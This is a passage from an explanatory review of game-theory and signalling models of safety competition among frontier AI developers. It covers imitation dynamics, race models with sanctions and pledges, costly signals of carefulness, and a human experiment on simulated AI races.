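| 3 | 10% | 45% | 18% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 21% | 27% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 10% | 38% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 88% |

The two middle columns are a better guide to whether a commitment lasts than the final one. An all-safe industry of four developers survives, on average, fewer than five experiments with racing before one of them takes over, while an industry of ten survives about 370. The difference arises because racing looks successful only once racers earn more than safe firms, which takes two racers in an industry of four and six in an industry of ten.

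The threshold of six depends on the invented payoffs, especially what a lone racer earns. If that payoff is *T* and the other payoffs stay the same, safety is favoured when *T* is below 3(*N* − 2)/*N*. This limit is 1 for three developers, 1.5 for four and 2 for six, and it approaches 3 as the industry grows. Selection strength, *β*, does not change the threshold, but it greatly changes how much of the time all developers are safe. With four developers, that share is just under half at *β* = 0.1 and about 5% at *β* = 3.

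Game theorists often use a simpler test called risk dominance. A practice is risk dominant if it earns more on average than the alternative against a rival who is equally likely to choose either one. In the example, safety earns 2 on average and racing earns 1.5, so safety is risk dominant. In a large population, the risk-dominant practice is also the one more likely to spread, because (*N* − 2)(*a* − *d*) > *N*(*c* − *b*) reduces to *a* + *b* > *c* + *d* when *N* is large. In an industry of four to six developers, the two tests can give different answers, as they do here, so a result based on risk dominance alone may overstate safety's chance of spreading.

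This is the opposite of the pricing models, in which restraint gets harder as firms are added. A firm in a pricing model considers whether cheating would raise its own profits, whereas an imitator copies whoever is doing better. With few rivals, a developer can come out ahead by reducing the others' earnings. This is clearest with only two developers, where a lone racer earns 2 when it could have earned 4, but its rival earns 0, so racing looks like the practice to copy.

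### A race with a finish line

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to AI. Pairs of developers from a population of 100 race through rounds of development. In each round a developer is either SAFE, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed *s*. The two also share some market revenue each round, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. A developer that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability *p*ᵣ, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

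Developers are always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. In the main example, the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000, revenue is 4 a round, safety costs 1 a round and *s* is 1.5. The prize is therefore worth 100 a round, far more than the revenue or the cost of safety.

When the prize dominates in this way, the model reduces to a small table of payoffs. These are per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. One unit is the amount each developer earns when both are safe.

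| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) | *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) |

Two unsafe developers split the prize but finish *s* times sooner. A lone unsafe developer gets the whole of it, hence the 2. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. Safety is risk dominant if 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5 these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78, and Han and colleagues name the three regions they create:

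- Below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where developers race and earn more by racing.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78 is the dilemma zone, where they would all earn more by being safe but copying leads them to race.
- Above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where the danger is so great that safety spreads unaided.

A 78% risk of ruin is enormous, and a smaller speed advantage would not lower this upper boundary much. It would still be 67% if cutting corners made a developer only slightly faster, because any lead wins the whole prize. But the lower boundary falls quickly as the speed advantage shrinks. Suppose that cutting corners makes a developer 5% faster and carries a 10% risk of ruin. Two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.945 each, so both do better if both are safe. An unsafe developer facing a safe one, however, earns 1.89. On these assumptions, an industry with modest risks and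 modest shortcuts is well inside the dilemma zone.

The dilemma zone contains two games. At *s* = 1.5 and *p*ᵣ below 0.67, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it is an assurance game, since a developer facing a safe rival does better by staying safe. Imitators drift into racing in both ranges, but a developer that trusted its rival to stay safe would race only in the lower one.

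The conditionally safe strategy makes no difference to these boundaries, which is surprising because retaliation mattered so much in the race models. A conditionally safe developer responds to an unsafe rival one round late. It then moves just as fast but never catches up, so the rival reaches the finish line first and takes the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also keep the lead they gain by cheating, but their model has no finish line. Profits flow for as long as no disaster happens, so years of open racing can outweigh a head start.

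In a long race, by contrast, developers care mostly about current income, because over a million rounds the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, against revenue of 4. If nobody detects unsafe work, always being safe is risk dominant against racing when *p*ᵣ exceeds 0.64, and conditional safety is when *p*ᵣ exceeds 0.25. Racing is collectively better up to 0.5, so between 0.25 and 0.5 conditional safety spreads even though the developers would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that range.

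Whether frontier AI is a short race or a long one depends partly on what developers believe. A developer is in a short race if it expects a permanent advantage from finishing first, whatever its current revenue, and in a long one if it expects rivals to overtake each generation of models. The companies may disagree about this, just as they may disagree about the hazard.

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by developers' average payoff, so "collectively better" does not account for harm to the public. If each ruined developer also caused the public a loss of twice what a safe developer earns, safety would be collectively better above a risk of 0.14 instead of 0.33. The innovation zone is therefore smaller than it looks whenever a disaster harms outsiders, so there is less danger of over-regulating it.

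### How the race changes with four developers

The boundaries above apply to races between two developers in a population large enough for risk dominance to decide the outcome, and both conditions matter for frontier AI. Han and colleagues vary the number of developers in a race while keeping the population at 100. With *m* developers, the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(*mH*ₘ*s*), where *H*ₘ is 1 + ½ + … + 1/*m*. At *s* = 1.5, it rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.92 with four and 0.94 with five, while the lower boundary stays at 0.33. The upper boundary rises because a race with more developers is more likely to include an unsafe one, and a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

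A smaller population also raises the upper boundary. If developers still race in pairs but the industry has *N* members, the upper boundary under the small-number condition is 1 − (*N* − 2)/(*s*(3*N* − 2)). This is 0.87 for an industry of four and 0.83 for an industry of six.

In frontier AI, however, the developers that watch and copy one another are also racing for the same prize. Putting all four in a single race removes the compliance zone. In any mix of safe and unsafe developers, only the unsafe ones ever win, so copying favours unsafe development at every level of risk short of certain ruin.

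Much of this follows from the assumption that a safe developer gets no part of the prize even when its unsafe rivals fail. If the unsafe developers instead fail together and the safe ones then share the prize, safety is favoured in the four-way race once *p*ᵣ exceeds *s*/(1 + *s*), which is 0.60 at *s* = 1.5. This version fits a scandal or lawsuit that ruins careless firms and leaves their customers looking for another supplier, but not a catastrophe that ends the market for everyone. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that hit safe rivals, and find that the short-race boundaries do not move. This finding offers limited reassurance, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival would have earned almost nothing even without the disaster.

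Later work has kept the basic shape of the model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses one version as a benchmark, in which predicted unsafe play drops from 98.0% at medium risk to 1.9% at high risk. That paper compares such predictions with choices made by language models, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares them with choices made by people.

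### Sanctions, and pledges that carry them

If retaliation in kind comes too late, safe developers need some other way to hold back an unsafe one. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), they can slow it directly, for example by reporting its misconduct to the authorities and the press or by refusing to collaborate with it. Punishing also slows the punisher. In the harshest case, both slow down so much that neither ever finishes, and safety is then risk dominant throughout the dilemma zone. But the same sanction also suppresses racing in the innovation zone. Rewards, such as sharing knowledge or staff with a safe developer, avoid this drawback and can speed up development in several of the scenarios the paper examines.

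Targeting sanctions better would require knowing which zone the industry is in, and nobody has the data. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers choose whether to commit to safety. Their model again has 100 developers racing in pairs. Before each race, the two may pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that pledges and then ignores safety can be sanctioned by its partner or by an outside institution, while one that never pledged can ignore safety without sanction.

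In the model, most developers race openly without pledging when risk is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the developers that take over are those that pledge, keep their word and punish partners that do not. At higher risks, developers tend to act safely without any pledge. Compared with sanctions alone, pledges with sanctions reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone and have little effect in the innovation zone.

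The outcome depends heavily on how much punishment slows the cheat relative to the punisher. In one case, the punisher drops from a speed of 1 to 0.7 to slow the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5, which leaves the cheat slower than the punisher. In the other case, the punisher gives up its entire speed of 1, and firms that pledge and then cheat can become established. An institution that also slows cheats by 1 has a similar effect to punishment by partners. If it slows them by only 0.5, more unsafe development remains in the dilemma zone.

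These pledges contain something like a competitor clause. Developers that pledge and punish are safe only with a partner that has also pledged, and they race against anyone else. In the earlier assurance game, two signatories would earn 4 each, while a signatory and an open racer would earn 1 each. Since the racer no longer gains at the signatory's expense, *b* equals *c* and the small-number handicap disappears. With four developers, the whole group would be safe 95% of the time, up from 27%. A clause that weakens the penalty for racing, as in the first section, can therefore also allow a pledge to spread, but only if developers know before they start who has really signed up.

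Without a sanction, a developer that signs the pledge but races anyway earns 2 from an honest signatory, which gets 0. The payoffs are then the same as in the original game, and the share of time spent safe returns to 27%. The unenforced pledge even favours cheats over open racers, which earn only 1 from an honest signatory, because signing gets the rival to slow down.

The sanction need not be huge. With these payoffs and four developers, safety is favoured over cheating if punishment reduces the cheat's payoff by over 0.5 more than it reduces the punisher's. The threshold is 1 for three developers and 0.2 for five. The sanction must also remain available. When every signatory is honest, those willing to punish earn exactly as much as those who are not, so they can gradually disappear by chance, and nobody notices until someone cheats. An outside institution avoids this problem because it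 does not compete with the developers and has no reason to copy those that do not punish.

A joining cost that is the same for every signatory does not keep cheats out, because it lowers the payoffs of honest and dishonest signatories equally. It does matter when signatories compete with open racers. Four developers can bear a joining cost of up to 3, the whole gain from mutual safety, if they incur it only once both sides have signed. The limit is 1 if they must incur it before they know whether the rival will sign. Han (2022) reports a similar pattern for cooperation more generally in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Commitments support cooperation when the cost of arranging them is low relative to the benefit and violators owe enough compensation to drive out fake signatories. Sharing the cost of arranging them also helps.

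Most frontier developers' promises look more like the unsanctioned pledge than the sanctioned one. The penalty for breaking a safety framework is mainly bad publicity, which seems unlikely to cut a developer's speed by two thirds, as the sanction in the main example does. It might be enough if it drove away staff or large customers. Rivals would also have to find out about the breach in time, so the problem of hidden models applies here too.

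### Are four or five companies a population?

An obvious objection to these models is that frontier developers do not behave like animals or small shops. There are only a handful of them, they employ people to anticipate their rivals' moves, and they differ in money, ownership and beliefs about the danger. Han illustrates the model with 100 development teams, which may be companies or nations, far more than exist at the frontier. The long-run shares are even harder to apply, because they describe an industry that has switched between practices many times, and frontier developers published their first safety framework only in 2023.

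Copying is also difficult because a developer can see that a rival is growing, but not whether it is growing because it skimped on safety. A practice that carries a small risk of disaster looks successful in every year without a disaster, so real imitators would learn about its benefits long before its dangers. In the models, developers compare average payoffs that already include the chance of ruin, which probably makes the models too optimistic about safety on this point.

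Managers may have good reason to copy rivals, because calculating the best response requires numbers that nobody has, such as the value of a lead or the size of the hazard. They may sensibly take a rival's success as evidence, and will find it easier to defend a decision to the board if other companies have made it too. The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic's first one is consistent with copying. But a company that foresaw public pressure or a new law might also have published one, so the spread does not show whether companies were copying each other or responding to what they expected.

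The small-number effect arises whenever developers care about how they compare with their rivals, even if they don't imitate each other. Companies that compete for the same researchers and investors have reasons to care about this.

Still, the effect is the part of the theory that depends most on how developers choose. In the industry of four, when two developers are safe and two are racing, the racers earn 1.67 each and the safe ones 1.33, so imitators are more likely to move towards racing. A racer that looked ahead would return to safety, because it would then have two safe rivals and one unsafe one and would earn 2.67. Developers that look ahead can therefore recover from two defections that would probably lead a group of imitators to abandon safety. The threshold of six developers, and the percentages that go with it, should not be applied to developers that look ahead.

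Other results hold whether developers imitate or calculate. In the assurance game, enough defections will tip the industry from safety to racing. In a single short race where *p*ᵣ is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(2*s*), racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so foresight does not help unless the developers expect to meet again or some sanction applies. Either kind of developer can exploit a pledge that carries no penalty for breaking it, but one that calculates will see the opportunity in advance.

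Foresight makes the most difference between 1 − 1/(2*s*) and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.67 to 0.78 in the example. In that range, imitators end up racing, while developers that expect one another to be safe have no reason to stop being safe. In an industry of four developers racing in pairs, this difference persists above that range, up to 0.87. The outcome in these cases depends on whether a developer believes its rivals' promises. The copying models leave this out, because their developers respond to what rivals earn and infer nothing about a company from its costly promises.

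## Signalling models: when safety spending shows that a developer is careful

Signalling models show when outsiders can learn something about a developer from its costly choices. Michael Spence introduced this kind of model to economics in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, the degree is informative even when the course taught nothing useful. Here the sender is the developer, which knows how careful it is, meaning how far it would go to keep its commitments when they become expensive. Its audience of customers, staff, regulators and rivals does not know this.

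### Separating and pooling

Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to any developer, and each chooses how many units of visible safety work to do. A unit costs a careful developer 1 and a careless one 2, so the work costs more than the reputation is worth above 10 units for a careful developer and above 5 for a careless one. If the audience trusts only developers that reach some level between 5 and 10, the careful ones will reach it and the careless ones won't, which is called a separating outcome. At level 6, for instance, a careful developer gains 4 overall, while a careless one would lose 2.

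The same costs also allow a pooling outcome, in which both types behave alike and the audience learns nothing. If the audience ignores safety work and treats every developer as average, neither type gains by doing any. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) states that, in a model of Spence's type, both separating and pooling equilibria exist when the reward lies between the two types' costs of signalling (here 6 and 12). A difference in costs therefore makes separation possible but does not guarantee it.

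Careful developers may even prefer pooling. If the audience believes that 60% of developers are careful, and the reward is proportional to its confidence, every developer earns 6 without signalling. Spending just enough to distinguish itself from careless developers would leave a careful developer with 5. On these numbers, a careful developer gains from proving itself only if the audience starts out believing that fewer than half of developers are careful.

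There are reasons to think safety work costs careless developers more than careful ones. A careful company already employs people who can test and secure models, and it would do some of the work anyway. If it would do 4 of the 6 units for its own purposes, the signal costs it only the other 2. The signal can be cheap for a careful developer and still be credible, as long as a careless one would find it too expensive.

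But a rich careless developer can hire the same people. If that brings its unit cost down to 1, no level of spending distinguishes it from a careful developer. Lost time may be a better signal than money, since a company determined to be first gives up more by waiting. This signal also fails when a company has already fallen behind, because it loses little by pausing even if it is careless.

The example also assumes that both types gain equally from a good reputation. If trust is worth 25 to a careless developer, it will copy up to 12.5 units, which is more than a careful developer would find worthwhile. Patell and Guest found the same problem among states. Among companies, which type gains more probably depends on the audience. A developer that intends to cut corners gains the most from lighter regulation, but it gains less from attracting safety researchers than a developer that will listen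 to them. A regulator should therefore be more sceptical than a job applicant about the same signal.

### How the signal fails

Suppose the industry has settled at level 6, half of the developers are careful, and the reward then rises from 10 to 30, perhaps because governments start buying only from trusted companies. Copying still costs a careless developer 12, which is now less than the reward, so it copies. Once everyone is at level 6, the spending no longer shows who is careful, so the audience's confidence returns to one half and the reputation is worth 15. After costs, careful developers earn 9 and careless ones earn 3. Neither type will stop spending, because the audience would assume that a developer that stopped was careless.

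A careful developer could distinguish itself again by doing 15 units of safety work, since copying that would cost a careless developer the full 30. But the careful developer would have to more than double its safety work, and the audience would have to learn to expect the higher level.

If careful developers are rarer, the signal keeps some of its value. Suppose only 20% are careful. Careless developers then copy them until only 40% of the developers at level 6 are careful. At that point the reputation is worth 12, and further copying brings no gain. This partly informative signal might still reassure a rival. In the first section's assurance game, a developer needed to be more than one third confident in its rival, so 40% would be enough. If the lone racer's payoff were 3 instead of 2, the developer would need to be more than 50% confident, and it would race.

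Competition can also make the signal too expensive for careful developers. If the reward is 10 again, but a careful developer's unit cost doubles to 2 because its safety engineers are badly needed on the next model, level 6 costs 12, which is more than the reward. The careful developer then stops signalling, and the audience can't tell which developers are careful.

The result is different if competition also doubles the careless developer's cost, to 4. Any level between 2.5 and 5 then separates the types, so careful developers can show that they are careful with less safety work than before. Safety spending can therefore fall across an industry and still show which developers are careful, though the public gets less safety. The audience also has to lower its expectations, because if it still expects 6 units, it will mistake a careful company doing 4 for a careless one.

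### Copying the work and copying its appearance

Spence assumed that education did not make workers more productive, so an applicant who studied only to impress employers produced nothing useful. Safety work, by contrast, can prevent accidents whatever the developer's motive. When the reward rose to 30 in the example, careless developers went from no safety work to 6 units each. Customers lost a way to tell careful developers from careless ones, but the industry as a whole became safer, so the public may well have been better off.

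If the reward stays at 10 but careless developers find a way to produce something that only looks like safety work, at 0.5 a unit, level 6 costs them 3, so they copy it. The audience loses the same information as before but gets no extra safety. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart, because every developer appears to be at level 6 in both. In practice, copying often mixes real safety work with imitation, as when a developer adopts embedded evaluation but gives the evaluators narrower access.

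*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives an example of how easy imitation can hurt honest senders. A professor writes a recommendation letter, and AI assistance reduces the effort of writing a strong one from 4 to 1. In the informative equilibrium, the chance that the recipient takes the letter into account drops from two thirds to one sixth. The professor ends up worse off, even though writing takes less effort, because there is no way to promise not to use the AI. Similarly, a developer that spent months on a long safety framework could get little credit if readers suspect that a rival generated a similar one in an afternoon.

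One response is to rely on evidence that is harder to manufacture. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), the sender can signal with a polished product, which AI makes easy to improve, and with a limited amount of hard evidence. In the least-cost separating outcome, the better type uses as much hard evidence as it can and makes up the rest with polish. This reduces the better type's spending without making it easier to imitate. For a frontier developer, the hard evidence might be test results that an outsider can reproduce, or the findings of an evaluator that the developer doesn't control.

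### Tied hands, sunk costs and two later additions

Spence's signal is a sunk cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares sunk costs with tied hands. A leader might sink costs by mobilising troops, which is expensive immediately, or tie hands by making a public threat and facing punishment from voters for backing down. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

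Where a state in Fearon's models risks war, a developer risks having to go through with a pause it no longer wants. The models rule out bluffing, but this result is less reassuring than it sounds because the reasoning behind it doesn't seem to apply in every real case, which puzzled Fearon himself.

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender's later conduct. Quek's instalment and reducible costs are the other two combinations of these features. The table lists frontier developers' commitments alongside some of the AI examples from CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner.

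| Mechanism | CSET's example | Developers' nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | Pause pledges and other promises in safety frameworks |
| Sunk costs | Large investments in testing facilities | Security already installed, and time already lost to a delay |
| Instalment costs | Sustained verification of AI systems | Embedded evaluators, and staff reassigned to safety |
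| Reducible costs | Investment in more interpretable models | Interpretability research, or a deposit that the developer forfeits if it breaks its word |

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its outputs, is a reducible cost if the developer recovers the money by acting carefully later. A company that intends to check its models thoroughly will need the tools anyway. Spending on this research is a weaker signal of carefulness if it also helps to build better products, because a careless company would recover its money too.

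Many commitments combine several mechanisms. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences before others had similar capabilities. The sales lost so far are a sunk cost, and the sales lost in each further month of restricted access are a continuing cost. But the announcement also advertised the model's capabilities. A careless company might welcome that publicity, so the decision is weaker evidence of care than the lost sales alone would suggest.

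The experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* give some idea of how people react to each kind of cost. In 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The threat cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to 10, and respondents rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry the threat out. These are the average ratings:

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
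|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three mechanisms, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. One explanation is that a low-cost signal shows how little the sender was willing to spend. If audiences judge developers in the same way, a token safety budget may be no more convincing than no budget. The evidence for instalment costs is the weakest, since the difference between no cost and a high cost could easily be due to chance. People may discount costs that a sender has not yet incurred, which would make a promise of future access for evaluators less persuasive than money already spent.

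The respondents judged threats between imaginary countries, and people may judge a company's promise of restraint differently. A signal can also be informative without changing what its audience does. In earlier experiments by Quek, senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

### Promises that bind both types

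Patell and Guest's formal models show that a commitment can work without revealing anything about who made it. In each model, a state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The state chooses how strong a signal to send, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the state gains overwhelming power through AI and decides whether to exploit it.

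Sunk and instalment costs never separate the two types in these models. Tied hands don't separate them in the basic version either, but they can change what the state does. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage, both types make the promise and keep it. The rival still can't tell which type the state is, but no longer needs to. Reducible costs, such as assets in escrow, have the same effect if they are large enough.

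A large enough penalty would make even a careless developer keep a pause pledge, so customers couldn't tell which developers are careful by seeing who keeps it. A regulator concerned only with whether developers will pause can look at the size of the penalty and ignore their motives, but motives still matter for anything the pledge doesn't cover.

The penalty also has to grow with the gain from breaking the commitment. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that looks enormous today could seem trivial to a state that AI has made much richer. Similarly, a fine or deposit that would deter a developer now might not deter it after several years of rapid growth.

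In their last model, the sender's type can change after it has signalled. Suppose a regulator loses 1 by distrusting a developer unnecessarily and 20 by trusting one that turns out to be careless. Even if the developer has proved it is careful today, the regulator should trust it only if the chance that it becomes careless before that trust is tested is at most 5%. That limit is hard to meet, because companies replace their chief executives and take on new investors. Past spending is weak evidence about new management, whereas a deposit still gives new managers a reason to keep the promise.

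### What audiences can observe

Outsiders also learn from things that a developer never meant as signals. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers can convey that their technology and methods are good for society. These include press releases, ethical principles, and what a company visibly does or doesn't do. The paper offers a conceptual framework rather than a formal model of developers.

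Rosenstock argues that a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it serve the same purpose. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't easily fake the leap. Poisonous frogs advertise with bright colours, but harmless frogs copy them. Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor modelled a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players could apologise after defecting, and found the two properties interchangeable. Either could allow cooperation to evolve, provided that the players met often enough and some were already willing to accept apologies.

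Signals can also remain useful despite some dishonesty. Shoppers keep trusting weight labels after meeting one dishonest seller, and sellers get away with more when the unit is as vague as a "bushel". Terms such as "adequate safeguards" give developers similar room to lower their standards slightly without saying anything plainly false. Rewarding a signal encourages this erosion, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Rosenstock therefore prefers demands that a company can best satisfy by actually behaving well, and is wary of concentrating on promises, since everyone wants credit for making a promise without the burden of keeping it.

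Developers currently control much of what the audience sees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that developers write their own voluntary commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and decide what to disclose. It rates these commitments as failing on four of its six governance dimensions and strained on the other two. In a signalling model, a sender that designs its own test can pick one that it can easily pass, and a careless sender will do so.

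A developer may also spend on safety for reasons that have little to do with its reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses, and assumes that accidents bring it no direct loss of reputation and no liability. The company still invests in safety because accidents are costly for its customers, who will pay for a safer model. Such spending shows what customers want, but it is weak evidence of how the developer would behave if safety and profit conflicted.

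### When there are only a few senders

With four or five developers, an audience can compare them directly. A customer choosing a supplier may only need to know which one is the most careful, so a developer may need to be only slightly ahead of the next. If all its rivals do nothing, a single unit of safety work puts it first. That unit costs a careless developer 2 and wins a prize of 10, so coming first is very weak evidence that a developer is careful.

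Rivals can respond by doing more. If they keep outbidding each other, a careless developer drops out at 5 units, which is also the lowest level that separates the types in the original example. If they must choose at the same time, the ranking is less reliable. Suppose that one careful and one careless developer compete, only the one in first place gains, and both bear their costs whatever the result. In equilibrium, each chooses its level at random. The careful one averages 2.5 units and comes first three times in four, while the careless one averages 1.25 units. The customer can still learn something from the ranking, but both companies do far less than the 6 units that a fixed standard could have led the careful one to do.

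Honest signals are also more vulnerable to mistaken copying when there are few developers. In an industry of two careful and two careless developers, with the reward at 10 and the careful ones at level 6, the careful developers earn 4 and the careless ones nothing. A careless developer that imitates success, as in the evolutionary models, will copy a careful one without realising that the same work will cost it twice as much. If both careless developers do this, the audience's confidence drops to one half and the signal is worth only 5. The careful developers now lose 1 each, so they too have a reason to stop. In an industry of 100, half of them careful, it would take 34 mistaken copiers to make the careful developers lose money.

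The copiers lose much more, 7 each, so they should give up first if they pay attention to their own results. An audience watching only four companies can also examine each one closely and may catch the copiers before the signal collapses.

*Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) cites an earlier finding from evolutionary work on finite populations that honest signalling before a game emerges only when it is costly. The paper's own model concerns threats. In it, 100 agents play a prisoner's dilemma and imitate those who do well. Some agents punish defectors and advertise this at a cost to themselves. The model also adds a type of defector who notices the advertisement and cooperates with the punisher from then on. The paper reports that such signals promote cooperation even when they are very costly, and suggests that the punishers who signal and the defectors who take notice depend on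 each other to survive.

This mechanism could be much weaker among a few developers, because each punisher has to punish one defector before the others start cooperating. With the payoffs from one of Cimpeanu and Han's examples, doing so leaves the punisher 4 points worse off than if both sides had cooperated. If every other defector then cooperates, a punisher in a population of 100 averages 0.96 per encounter over 99 encounters, close to the 1 from full cooperation. In a population of four, the punisher averages −0.33 over three encounters, which is worse than the 0 from mutual defection. In a population of five, it averages 0. The calculation assumes that punishers must punish someone again every round. Frontier developers would presumably remember a punishment for longer, which would spread the loss over more encounters.

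## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

In each model so far, developers choose by an assumed rule. Researchers can test some of these assumptions in experiments, where they set the payoffs and observe what people or AI systems choose. The experiment closest to AI development is in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where pairs of volunteers played the role of companies in a version of Han and colleagues' race.

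### A race between two people

In each round, the two players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The players earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

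Whoever had gone furthest then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike the losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The first four rows of the table show a player's expected points, calculated with the paper's formulas, when each side is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The fifth row follows from those four, and the last shows how often the participants chose unsafe from the second round on.

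| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Confidence in the rival needed to choose safety | None is enough | 68% | 3% |
| Participants' unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At a maximum of 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the players earn slightly more if they both race. At 60% and 90%, they are in an assurance game. A player needs to be fairly sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself at 60%, but at 90% almost any trust is enough. The participants nevertheless raced just as often at 90% as at 60%.

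In May 2024, before collecting any data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected players to act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the data supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the 10% group later because their revised model predicted a clearer difference there. Its members did race more than the others, but the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically clear in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

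The prize may explain why people took such large risks. A player could win all of it by being unsafe once more than its rival. Suppose the prize is 100 points and the race has nine rounds, with each unsafe choice adding 10 percentage points to a player's risk of a setback, up to 90%. If both players have been unsafe five times, each has a 50% chance of a setback, so its half of the prize is worth 25 points on average. If one makes a sixth unsafe choice, its risk rises to 60%, but it now stands to win the whole prize, which is worth 40 points on average. Each player therefore has a reason to be unsafe once more than the other, and both can end up taking more risk than either wanted.

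### Following a rival and falling behind

The paper's main findings, including the one in its title, come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people. The researchers looked for other patterns after their predictions had failed, which makes it more likely that some of these findings are due to chance. A new experiment would have to confirm them.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to do what their rivals had just done. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of being unsafe (the chance of an unsafe choice divided by the chance of a safe one) were 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 70%. In the fullest version, an unsafe choice by the rival made the odds 1.8 times as high for a player who had been safe (*p* = 0.002, meaning that so strong a link would rarely appear by chance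 if none existed).

Some pairs may have been more eager to race than others, which would make each player's choices resemble the rival's even if neither was reacting to the other. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the *p*-value rose to 0.057. Players probably did react to their rivals, but the effect may be much weaker than the main analysis suggests.

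People who chose the unsafe option in the first round had 34% higher odds of choosing it later. In the fullest analysis, the odds were 24% higher, and the link could more easily be due to chance.

The effect of falling behind depended on what had just happened. This table shows how much a player's odds of acting unsafely changed with each step it was behind, calculated from the coefficients of the fullest analysis.

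| Choices in the previous round | Change in odds for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

The first row barely supports the paper's title. Its *p*-value is 0.048, which rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the first-round choice. In the last two rows, players who were already racing were less likely to continue if they were behind.

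Part of that reversal may arise because unsafe choices put a player ahead, so the leaders will include many people who were inclined to race anyway. Winners made unsafe choices 16 percentage points more often than losers. This selection effect could hide some of the pressure that followers feel. Researchers could measure that pressure more directly by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

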